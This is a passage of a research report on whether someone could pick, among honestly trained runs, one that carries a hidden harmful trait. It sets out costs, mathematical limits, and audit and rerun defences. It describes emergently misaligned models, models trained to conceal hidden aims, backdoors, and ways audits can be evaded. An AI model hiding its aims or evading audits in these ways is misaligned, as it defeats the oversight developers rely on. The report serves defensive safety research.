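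The choice of checkpoint matters only when the model acquires the skill and the trait at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. The misalignment appeared so early that no checkpoint was free of it while keeping 90 per cent of the task performance.

### How much the data decide

Other work on emergent misalignment suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the data and less on the seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give directly harmful recommendations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of OpenAI models, found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary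 version.

Separate training runs may reach similar internal states. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who found similar patterns of internal activity behind misalignment in independently fine-tuned models. They could use the pattern from one model to suppress bad behaviour in another. If runs converge like this, someone choosing among them has fewer distinct outcomes to pick from.

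Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the updates changed during training. They were looking for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned on other subjects. They found no strong example, and the apparent gaps in alignment shrank as they tested the models on more answers. The experiment varied this schedule and not the seed, so it doesn't rule out rare exceptions.

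In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment brittle. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. In contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods.

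These views are compatible if the effect is easy to produce in many models but its strength depends on details of the data. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this, since insecure code consistently misaligned 2 of 12 open models and medical advice misaligned all 12. However, the effect's sensitivity to answer length does not show that it is also sensitive to the seed.

In one case, the seed does seem to decide the result. In the experiment summarised in *weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers trained a model to act like an American president whenever a number hidden in the prompt matched that president's place in the sequence, but left some presidents out of the training data. With some seeds, the model learned the pattern and acted like the missing presidents too, while with others it failed. The successful runs went from chance to perfect accuracy during the second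 pass through the data, with no matching change in training loss.

This behaviour is closer to a hidden trait than anything in the other studies, because it appears only when a prompt contains a trigger that the model never saw in training. Unlike the outliers in *PolyPythias*, the runs that learned it would not stand out in a log of training loss. But the researchers had built the data around the pattern. A selector could exploit a similar pattern in an honest recipe only if it were there by accident.

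### Seeds in ordinary post-training

Evidence from harmless data is more relevant to the selection scheme. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, even though neither dataset contained safety-related questions.

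The seed probably had some effect on how unsafe the models became. In the widest gap, one run fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests and a sibling fulfilled 82 per cent. The models choose their words partly at random, which gives each score, based on 440 requests, a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points. Five identical models would typically have scores within 5 points of each other, so this randomness probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although the gap was the most extreme of many comparisons. Some differences also remained when Fraser and colleagues switched off the randomness in the answers. Someone choosing among the runs could probably have found a somewhat less safe model, but not one whose safety differed in kind from its siblings'.

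The seed can have larger effects on behaviour that is less obviously about safety. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After comparing several recipes, they repeated one with three seeds. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a wider range than any difference they had found between recipes. The share of answers that were not in the requested format was 10, 41 and 3 per cent. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 85 to 17 per cent, apparently because it started answering "unknown" instead.

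Other behaviours held steady. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. This may be because nearly every reasoning example in the training data demonstrated these habits, so chance had little effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the language measure was at its maximum and had little room to vary, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability.

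They also worked out how many seeds a fair comparison between two recipes would need:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds for each recipe, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The two $z$ terms are 1.96, for a 5 per cent significance level, and 1.28, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect of 6.3 points would need about 11 seeds per recipe. This number is uncertain because $\sigma$ is estimated from only three runs, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Safety studies with two seeds therefore have far too few to measure how much runs vary.

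The three reinforcement-learning runs in *MLToolBench* differed little on average, but reinforcement learning after fine-tuning could still remove a trait that someone had selected for among fine-tuned models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave one of their Greek models a further round of training that rewarded correct answers. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent, but the model still reasoned in Greek, which did not affect the reward. If this pattern holds more widely, a trait selected early is most likely to last when it does not affect the rewards in later training.

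## How many runs a selector would need

The number of training runs a selector needs depends mainly on how often honest training produces the trait. The estimates here are calculations, not experimental results, although some of the inputs are measured.

### The odds of finding one

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run gives a model that has the trait and also passes the developer's evaluations. A run fails to give one with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

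$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of success, the selector needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A trait that appears in one run in ten takes about 29 runs to find, and one that appears in one run in a hundred takes about 300. If the evaluations reject half of the models that have the trait, $p$ halves and the number of runs needed roughly doubles.

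Agent-439, the maze agent with an unusual tendency to seek white gems, was one of 512 agents. At that frequency, a selector would need about 1,530 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a similar agent. The chance would be 50 per cent after 355 runs and 63 per cent after 512. At 40 minutes each, 1,530 runs would take 1,020 GPU hours and cost roughly $2,000 at $2 an hour.

The frequency is very uncertain, though. Across its confidence interval, the search could take from 270 to 60,000 runs, and a behaviour named in advance would probably be rarer than one in 512. One in 512 is still a convenient figure for estimating how many runs a search might need.

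### The cost for a language model

The same search costs far more with a large language model, and the amount depends on which part of training the selector repeats. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU hours for each stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger models have 32 billion parameters. Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons at length first, start from the same base model. The table uses a price of $2 per GPU hour, the same price *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used for its own costs.

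| What the selector repeats | GPU hours per run | GPU hours for 1,530 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | 0.67 | 1,020 | $2,000 |
| Preference training only (Instruct) | 775 | 1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| All Instruct post-training | 7,128 | 10.9 million | $22 million |
| All Think post-training | 96,561 | 148 million | $295 million |
| The shared base | 1,120,912 | 1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |

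Preference training is a short stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. Think costs so much more to train than Instruct because it has to generate very long answers during reinforcement learning.

Repeating pretraining would clearly cost too much. The $3.4 billion in the table is for a model well short of the frontier. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million each, 1,530 runs would cost $153 billion. Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered experiments like theirs infeasible on frontier models. That seems right for training whole models but less so for short post-training stages. Another open model, like Olmo, used far less compute for post-training than for pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU hours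 for its pretraining and 4,000 for all of its post-training.

A frontier company might not notice a bill of $22 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The search would have added about 0.4 per cent to the $5 billion. However, post-training a frontier model probably costs much more than post-training Olmo, so the true percentage would probably be higher.

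The selector might also try to use runs that other people have already done. Morrison and colleagues found that more than 91 per cent of the compute in every post-training stage of Olmo 3 went to development, such as failed runs and trials of different settings. According to a post-training guide from Manning, a technical publisher, developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, and running multiple seeds is a normal part of applying a recipe thoroughly.

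Development of Olmo's preference training used about 65,000 GPU hours, enough for 99 more runs of that stage for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Those runs would have about an 18 per cent chance of including a trait that appears in one run in 512. Development of the reinforcement learning used 1.3 million GPU hours, enough for only 13 more Think runs, which would have a 2.5 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the trait would have to appear in about 3 per cent of runs with 99 to choose from, or about 21 per cent with 13. These estimates are too generous, because Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody would release one of those as the 32-billion-parameter model.

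Finding out how common rare traits are in small language models would take much less compute. *LinMix* (2026) reports training 1,024 models with 100 million parameters each in about 1,800 GPU hours in total. These models differed in their mix of training data, but a maze-style experiment that varied only the seed would need a similar amount of compute. The runs were short, and models this small may be incapable of the traits that matter most. Training larger models more fully takes far more compute. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 5,700 GPU hours for one model with a billion parameters, so 1,024 of them would take 5.8 million GPU hours.

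### Telling which run has the trait

The selector has to recognise a run with the trait as well as produce one. Suppose the private test never misses the trait but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the models without it. Of 1,530 runs, about 3 have the trait, and the test flags all of them along with about 15 others. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged models have the trait.

In general, if the test detects a fraction $s$ of models with the trait and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of flagged models that really have it is

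$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

This share reaches one half with a perfectly sensitive test only if the false alarm rate is about as low as the frequency of the trait, here 0.2 per cent. A test that misses half the true cases also doubles the number of runs needed.

Retesting helps if the false alarms are due to chance. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 95 per cent of the models flagged by both would have the trait. But a model can also be flagged consistently for the wrong reason. A model that praises a politician in every test conversation might be loyal to that politician, or it might praise everyone. Repeating the same questions can't distinguish these cases, so the selector would need a different test.

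A trait that rarely appears also takes more testing to detect. If a model with the trait acts on it in one conversation in 1,000, the selector needs about 3,000 conversations per model to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, or about 4.6 million conversations for 1,530 candidates. Even ordinary evaluation takes a noticeable amount of time. Ettinger and colleagues spent 36 hours on one set of fine-tuning runs, then about another 12 evaluating, merging and confirming the resulting checkpoints.

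### Why selection can't produce an arbitrary trait

Even with a perfect private test, a selector choosing among $n$ runs can make any given outcome at most $n$ times as likely as it was in a single run.

To see why, take any outcome $A$, such as "the model is loyal to a particular official", and let $q$ be its probability in one run. The selector can release a model with outcome $A$ only if at least one of the $n$ runs produced it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

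$$P(\text{released model has } A) \leq P(\text{some run has } A) \leq \underbrace{q + q + \dots + q}_{n} = nq$$

The proof makes no assumption about how the selector chooses, so it holds for any test, however clever. It also doesn't require the runs to be independent.

Choosing one run out of $n$ can add at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information to the released model, because that is how many bits it takes to specify the choice. For 1,000 runs, the limit is about 10 bits, roughly enough to specify two letters of the alphabet.

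Suppose the selector wants a model that turns harmful when given one particular password of 12 random letters and digits. There are about $3 \times 10^{21}$ such passwords, and nothing in honest training favours the selector's. Even if every model responded to one of them, 1,000 runs would give the selector a chance of at most one in $3 \times 10^{18}$. Someone who poisons the data, however, can write the password into it. A selector could instead search a finished model for an input that already makes it misbehave, but anyone with access to the model could do the same without influencing which run the developer releases.

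Selection is also unlikely to produce a rare loyalty. If one honest run in a million would be loyal to a given official, the chance of getting at least one such model from 1,000 runs is at most 0.1 per cent. Selection works much better for traits that training already produces fairly often. A weakness that appears in 5 per cent of runs would appear in at least one of 30 runs about 79 per cent of the time. When it does appear, a selector with a good test could almost certainly release a model that has it.

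Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied the same mathematics in another setting, where a language model writes $n$ answers and a scoring system keeps the best. They measured how far this shifts the distribution of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes each answer it returns. Earlier papers had treated this as exactly

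$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper limit. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the better one is chosen whenever it appears. The true divergence in this case never exceeds $\ln 2$, or one bit, however many answers the model writes.

A training run is also a random draw, so the result should carry over to choosing among models. For 1,000 runs the formula gives 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. This is a little under the earlier figure of 10 bits because it is an average, while 10 bits is the most any single outcome can gain. As in the two-answer example, if half of all honest runs already have a trait, selection can add at most one bit, and runs beyond the first few hardly help.

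### Several rounds of selection

A selector could get around the limit by choosing more than once. They might pick the best of $n$ models, train it further in $n$ separate runs, and pick again. Each round can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $n$, so $k$ rounds can multiply it by up to $n^k$ using only $nk$ runs. Morrison and colleagues count at least six stages in Olmo's development, each with its own experiments. Choosing among ten runs at each of six stages could in principle make an outcome a million times as likely, whereas choosing once among 60 runs could make it at most 60 times as likely.

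In practice the gain would probably be much smaller. Every round has to bring the model closer to the trait, and the private test has to detect this partial progress. That seems plausible for a general tendency, such as going along with a user's unsafe requests, but with a random password there is no partial progress to detect. Later training could also undo the selector's gains, and some developers combine runs in ways that might dilute a trait. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, merged two parallel runs partway through training the 32-billion-parameter base model.

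Several rounds of selection would not look strange, because developers already work this way. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to make an improved model. Selecting in stages may also be efficient, based on some evidence from text generation. Beirami and colleagues note that picking among short blocks of text as a model writes them generally gives similar results to picking among whole answers, with about a tenth as many samples.

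### Traits that vary by degree

Many traits vary by degree. Models can be more or less willing to help with unsafe requests, for example, and a selector could take the most willing one. If the trait follows a normal distribution across runs, the highest of 100 runs is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, so ten times as many runs adds only 0.7 standard deviations.

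*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits on such gains from how often extreme values occur in the starting distribution. For a normal distribution, the gain is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, where $D$ is the divergence. With the formula above for $D$, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations for 100 runs and 3.4 for 1,000, so a selector who takes the most extreme run already gets close to the maximum.

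How much a selector can gain depends on how widely the runs vary. The accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers on heavily pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across runs. The worst of 1,000 runs would be about 8 points below average, which is a weakness but too small to call sabotage. The gain is smaller still if the selector's private test is noisy. If test results correlate at 0.5 with the true trait, the selector gets half the gain that a perfect test would give.

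The normal distribution also gives poor estimates when runs fall into distinct groups, as the 100 copies of BERT did. A selector who wants a model from the rarer group again needs about $3/p$ runs.

Choosing an extreme model can leave a mark on its other scores. Suppose the trait has a correlation of $r$ with the developer's evaluation score, and let $m_n$ be the average extreme for $n$ runs, so that $m_{1000}$ is 3.2. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen model's score should differ from the average by about

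$$r \times m_n$$

standard deviations. With $r$ at −0.5 and 1,000 runs, the selector's favourite would typically score 1.6 standard deviations below average, worse than about 95 per cent of its siblings. A colleague could reasonably ask why anyone wants to release it. If the correlation were positive, the same model would look like an excellent choice on merit.

A careful selector can avoid the mark by looking only at the part of the trait that has nothing to do with the score. The gain then falls to $\sqrt{1-r^2} \times m_n$. For 1,000 runs this gives:

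| Strength of correlation | Average shift in score | Gain in trait if the score stays average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

A selector can pick a model with an ordinary score without giving up much of the hidden trait, unless the trait and the score are strongly correlated. An unusual score would therefore mostly expose a careless selector. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy and gender stereotyping. With correlations that weak, the most stereotyped of 1,000 models would differ from the average in accuracy by only about 0.7 or 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the test, which is too little to attract attention. Developers who run many different evaluations have a better chance of noticing the selection, because a combination of scores may track the trait more closely than any single score.

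### What reruns can rule out

Defenders could use the same limit by rerunning the recipe 300 times with fresh seeds and testing every model for a particular trait. If none has it, solving the formula for $n$ for $p$ instead lets the developer be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below about 1 per cent. If $p$ is that low, a selector choosing among 30 runs of the recipe has at most about a 30 per cent chance of releasing a model with the trait, or 26 per cent if the runs are independent.

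That isn't very reassuring for 300 reruns. They would cost about $4.3 million for Instruct's post-training and $58 million for Think's. More generally, if $m$ reruns show no case and the selector had $n$ candidates, the limit is about

$$\frac{3n}{m}$$

To get the limit down to 1 per cent with 30 candidates, the developer would need 9,000 reruns. Cutting the number of candidates lowers the limit without any extra reruns. With 3 candidates, the original 300 reruns give a limit of 3 per cent, which would take 3,000 reruns with 30 candidates. But the developer has to know the real number of candidates, and a selector has every reason to understate it.

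These limits apply only to a trait that the defender can test for. The same problem arises when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine such trials, gives the same rule of three divided by the number of patients, but recommends first checking how thoroughly the trial was monitored for harm. If the test catches only half of the models with the trait, 300 clean reruns put $p$ below 2 per cent instead of 1, and the limit for 30 candidates rises to 60 per cent. The selector has an advantage because they know which trait they want, while the defender has to guess.

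The reruns also need to be independent and to resemble the selector's candidates. Three hundred post-training runs from one pretrained model may all lack a trait that most runs from another pretrained model would have. This doesn't matter if the selector's candidates came from the same pretrained model, but if they didn't, the reruns are closer to one observation than to 300. Shared pretraining also limits a selector who needs rare traits. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their 100 models from five pretrained copies of BERT, so a selector choosing among them would effectively have five options for any trait that pretraining decides. Checkpoints from a single run are likely to be even more alike.

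Candidates from a sweep cause a different problem, because their settings vary and some settings may produce the trait more often than others. The limit on the selector then becomes the sum of the separate probabilities,

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

and rerunning only the released recipe says little about the rest. If one of the other settings produced the trait in half of its runs, a selector could have found it quickly there. They would then have to justify releasing a model trained with those settings, and the developer could rerun that recipe instead.

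## Auditing the chosen model and comparing it with its siblings

A developer who suspects that someone has cherry-picked a model can audit the finished model for undisclosed behaviours or aims, or compare it with its siblings. Auditors have found hidden aims in several experiments, but mostly through traces of deliberate training that a selected model would lack. Comparing siblings tests for selection more directly, but it works well only if the auditor knows which trait to measure.

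### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports the best-known test of whether audits work. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden aim. Four other teams then tried to discover the aim without knowing how the first team had trained the model.

The aim was to please reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had never practised on, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general. At first it readily admitted this, so the trainers also taught it never to admit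 it.

After investigating freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue. The teams had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams could examine both the model's internals and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed.

Auditors who talked to the model found many odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, but not the reason for them. When asked to rate its own character, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer. When that start looked like a private note about what to leave out, the model sometimes continued by saying that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

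The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the active features until finding one that responded to documents about reward-model errors. After finding these documents, a team could read the full list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

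Anthropic later checked how much the autoencoder had contributed. Searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence found the documents just as well. The autoencoder did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe that included chocolate. The search found only other recipes, while the autoencoder showed that features about reward-model errors were active as the model wrote the recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

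All three successful teams found the answer through the training documents. An auditor who searched a selected model's training data would find only the approved data, which its siblings were also trained on. Anthropic warns that real cases may not come with a small set of data that explains everything, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so its failure alone doesn't show which of the two it needed.

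### An automated auditor and 56 models

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench*, the set of 56 practice models, therefore includes an AI agent to do the auditing. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on programming tests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it and with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each version to resist admitting the behaviour, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one.

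The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. *AuditBench* reports 16 attempts for each model and each set of tools:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
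| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without it, the three best techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent neglected them. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped on some targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker resistance training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On those given the stronger resistance training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

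The best tools seem to have worked partly by getting models to reproduce their training data. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. With a helper, this exposed the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of attempts on the models trained on documents, whose training data was in the same format. It helped much less with the models trained on conversations. One of the conversation-trained models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

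A selected model would have no special batch of training documents or conversations about its trait to reproduce. In that respect it most resembles the models that learned from demonstrations alone, which were the hardest to audit when they also had strong resistance training. The average success rate on those models across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that monitoring the training data worked much better against planted loyalties than questioning the model.

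An auditor can have good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One AuditBench model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The records of test conversations described this directly, but the auditing agent mistook it for sycophancy. An accidental trait might be even harder to recognise, because it may not fit any category the auditor has in mind.

The success rates may also overstate the auditor's ability. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The researchers add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make these behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge across more of it. They also didn't remove the quirks that the original model already had, so an agent could report one of those instead. A selected trait would be a quirk of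 this kind, and an auditor would have to work out which of many quirks someone had wanted.

### Finding an aim without the training data

The natural language autoencoder, a newer tool, has had some success without using the training data. It consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Researchers train the two copies together, and descriptions that preserve more information score better.

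Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new round of the auditing game with an AI agent as the auditor. Without access to the training data, the agent found the model's hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, and in under 3 per cent when it had only other tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a typical success in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's internal activity, which labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

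This is the best evidence so far that an audit can succeed where there is no incriminating data to find. But the model could hold that label internally only because it had read documents about reward-model errors, and the tool began as a copy of the same model. A selected model might have no concept of its own trait. The copies of BERT that confused subject and object, for example, had learned a bad rule without reading a description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the tool helped explain odd behaviours but didn't significantly increase the number the agent discovered. For a selected trait, discovering the behaviour may be most of the problem. The tool's descriptions can also be false, and the researchers trust recurring themes more than single details.

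Two other methods may help. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that its oracles gave the best results to date on three of four auditing tasks, even though they had never been trained on activity from the fine-tuned models being audited. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours without the auditor knowing what triggered them. An auditor of a selected model would also have to work without a known trigger. No one has yet compared the method with other audits.

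Tools for looking inside a model may matter more in future. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was concern that auditors will catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If the trend continues, the prompting techniques that did best in AuditBench could become less reliable.

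### A trait that nobody taught the model to hide

Auditors of a selected model would at least not be dealing with one that had been trained to conceal its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much such training matters in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the auditing-game model from Llama 3.3 70B and had an automated interrogator question it at each stage. Before the model was trained to conceal its aim, the interrogator got it to reveal that aim. When a user only asked about its odd style, the model explained that reward models favoured that style and cited the invented study described in its training documents. After the concealment training, such confessions fell almost to zero, as did the success rate of two techniques that make a model speak outside its role as the assistant.

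The model's internals still contained a clue, a feature that was active whenever the model exploited any reward-model error. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether an auditing team would have understood the feature, which also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects.

A selected model is more like the version that had not yet learned to conceal its aim, so if it knows about its trait, asking may be enough. But the rebuilt model was able to explain itself so well because it had learned from text describing its own behaviour. AuditBench's models confessed less readily when they had learned from demonstrations than when they had learned from descriptions. A model might know even less about a trait that arose by chance, so asking might not reveal it.

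If only one in ten models with the trait didn't disclose it, a selector who needed such a model would have to do about ten times as many runs. This seems a serious obstacle for an elaborate aim such as loyalty to a person, which a model would probably have to represent in some form to act on it. It's a much smaller obstacle for a weakness such as failing to notice a certain kind of security flaw, because the model may have nothing to disclose.

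### Comparing a model with other models

Comparing a model with others can reveal a trait that it can't describe. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with patterns shared by a panel of other models, then examines whatever those patterns don't explain. The researchers planted three aims, including promoting a fictional brand of dessert. They found features for all three in this remainder, and suppressing these features stopped the behaviour completely. However, they already knew which prompts brought out each aim. Siblings would make a natural panel for a selected model, since they share everything with it except the results of chance.

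Researchers have used repeated training to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a client who pays a cloud company to train a model and fears that the company will add a backdoor. The client divides the training into short stretches and sends some of them to several companies at once, all starting from the same checkpoint. Honest companies should return models that differ only by chance, while a company that also trains in a backdoor should return a model that differs more from the rest.

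The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models and looks for the group of distances that vary least, which should be those between honest models. A statistical test then checks whether the distances from the main company's model fit that group. Comparing weights directly could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can keep the weights close to the honest ones by training the backdoor in slowly. Jia and colleagues instead compare how each model's answers change when parts of an input are hidden.

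The experiment simulated 16 companies, eight honest and eight using different backdoors, and was repeated 15 times under varied conditions. The method classified 239 of the 240 companies correctly (99.6 per cent) and wrongly flagged one honest company as using a backdoor.

That result depends on several assumptions:

- The companies don't collude, and no two attackers use the same backdoor.
- Enough of the companies are honest. The standard version of the test needed about six honest ones to stay above 95 per cent accuracy.
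- Chance differences stay small. When Jia and colleagues made each training update ten times larger, the honest models scattered so widely that the method could no longer pick them out.
- The model is a classifier. Nearly all the tests used images, with one small test on BERT, and the behavioural measure doesn't work for models that generate text.

The client can also save money by replicating only part of the training, but this can miss tampering. Replicating a tenth of the steps on five extra servers adds half the cost of the original run and gives only a 10 per cent chance of catching an attacker who tampers with a single step.

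None of this would catch a selector, because the method and exact replay of the training steps both detect departures from the training recipe, and the selected run followed the recipe throughout. Jia and colleagues mention an attack closer to selection, implanting a backdoor only by reordering clean training examples. They argue that the resulting update would still look unlike one from a random order. A selector's run used a random order, so it would pass that check too. Detecting selection requires comparing the released model's trait with the range of that trait among honest runs.

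### A rank test for siblings

The simplest such comparison uses ranks. No one appears to have published this test for trained models, so its performance here comes from calculation and not from experiment. The auditor picks a trait, reruns the recipe $k$ times with fresh seeds, and measures the trait in the released model and in all the reruns. If nobody chose the released model for the trait, it is just one more draw from the same recipe, and each of the $k+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the released model comes top is therefore

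$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With 19 reruns, an honest developer's released model has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so an auditor who alleges cherry-picking whenever that happens will wrongly accuse an honest developer 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't assume any particular distribution for the trait. An auditor equally suspicious of the lowest score needs 39 reruns for the same error rate.

The chance of catching a selector is just as easy to work out. Suppose the selector had $n$ candidates and released the one with the highest score. The released model beats all the reruns exactly when the highest of all $n+k$ scores belongs to one of the selector's candidates. Every run is equally likely to have that score, so the chance is

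$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

With 19 reruns, the test would catch a selector who had three candidates about 14 per cent of the time, one who had 30 about 61 per cent of the time, and one who had 100 about 84 per cent of the time. More reruns don't help much if the rate of false alarms stays the same. Even if the auditor could run the recipe without limit and flag any model in the top 5 per cent, the test would catch a selector with 30 candidates only 79 per cent of the time. The test is weak against a selector with few candidates because $n$ candidates can make an outcome at most $n$ times as likely, so such a selector can't have shifted the trait very far.

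A rank also doesn't measure how far ahead the released model is. If it is dangerously disloyal and its 19 siblings are ordinary, the rank test still gives a chance of 1 in 20. The evidence is a little stronger when a trait is either present or absent. If the trait appears in a share $p$ of honest runs, the chance that the released model has it and none of the 19 reruns do is $p(1-p)^{19}$, which is at most about 1.9 per cent. For a trait as rare as Agent-439's preference for gems appeared to be, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent, but establishing that the trait is so rare would take far more than 19 reruns.

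### Testing for many traits

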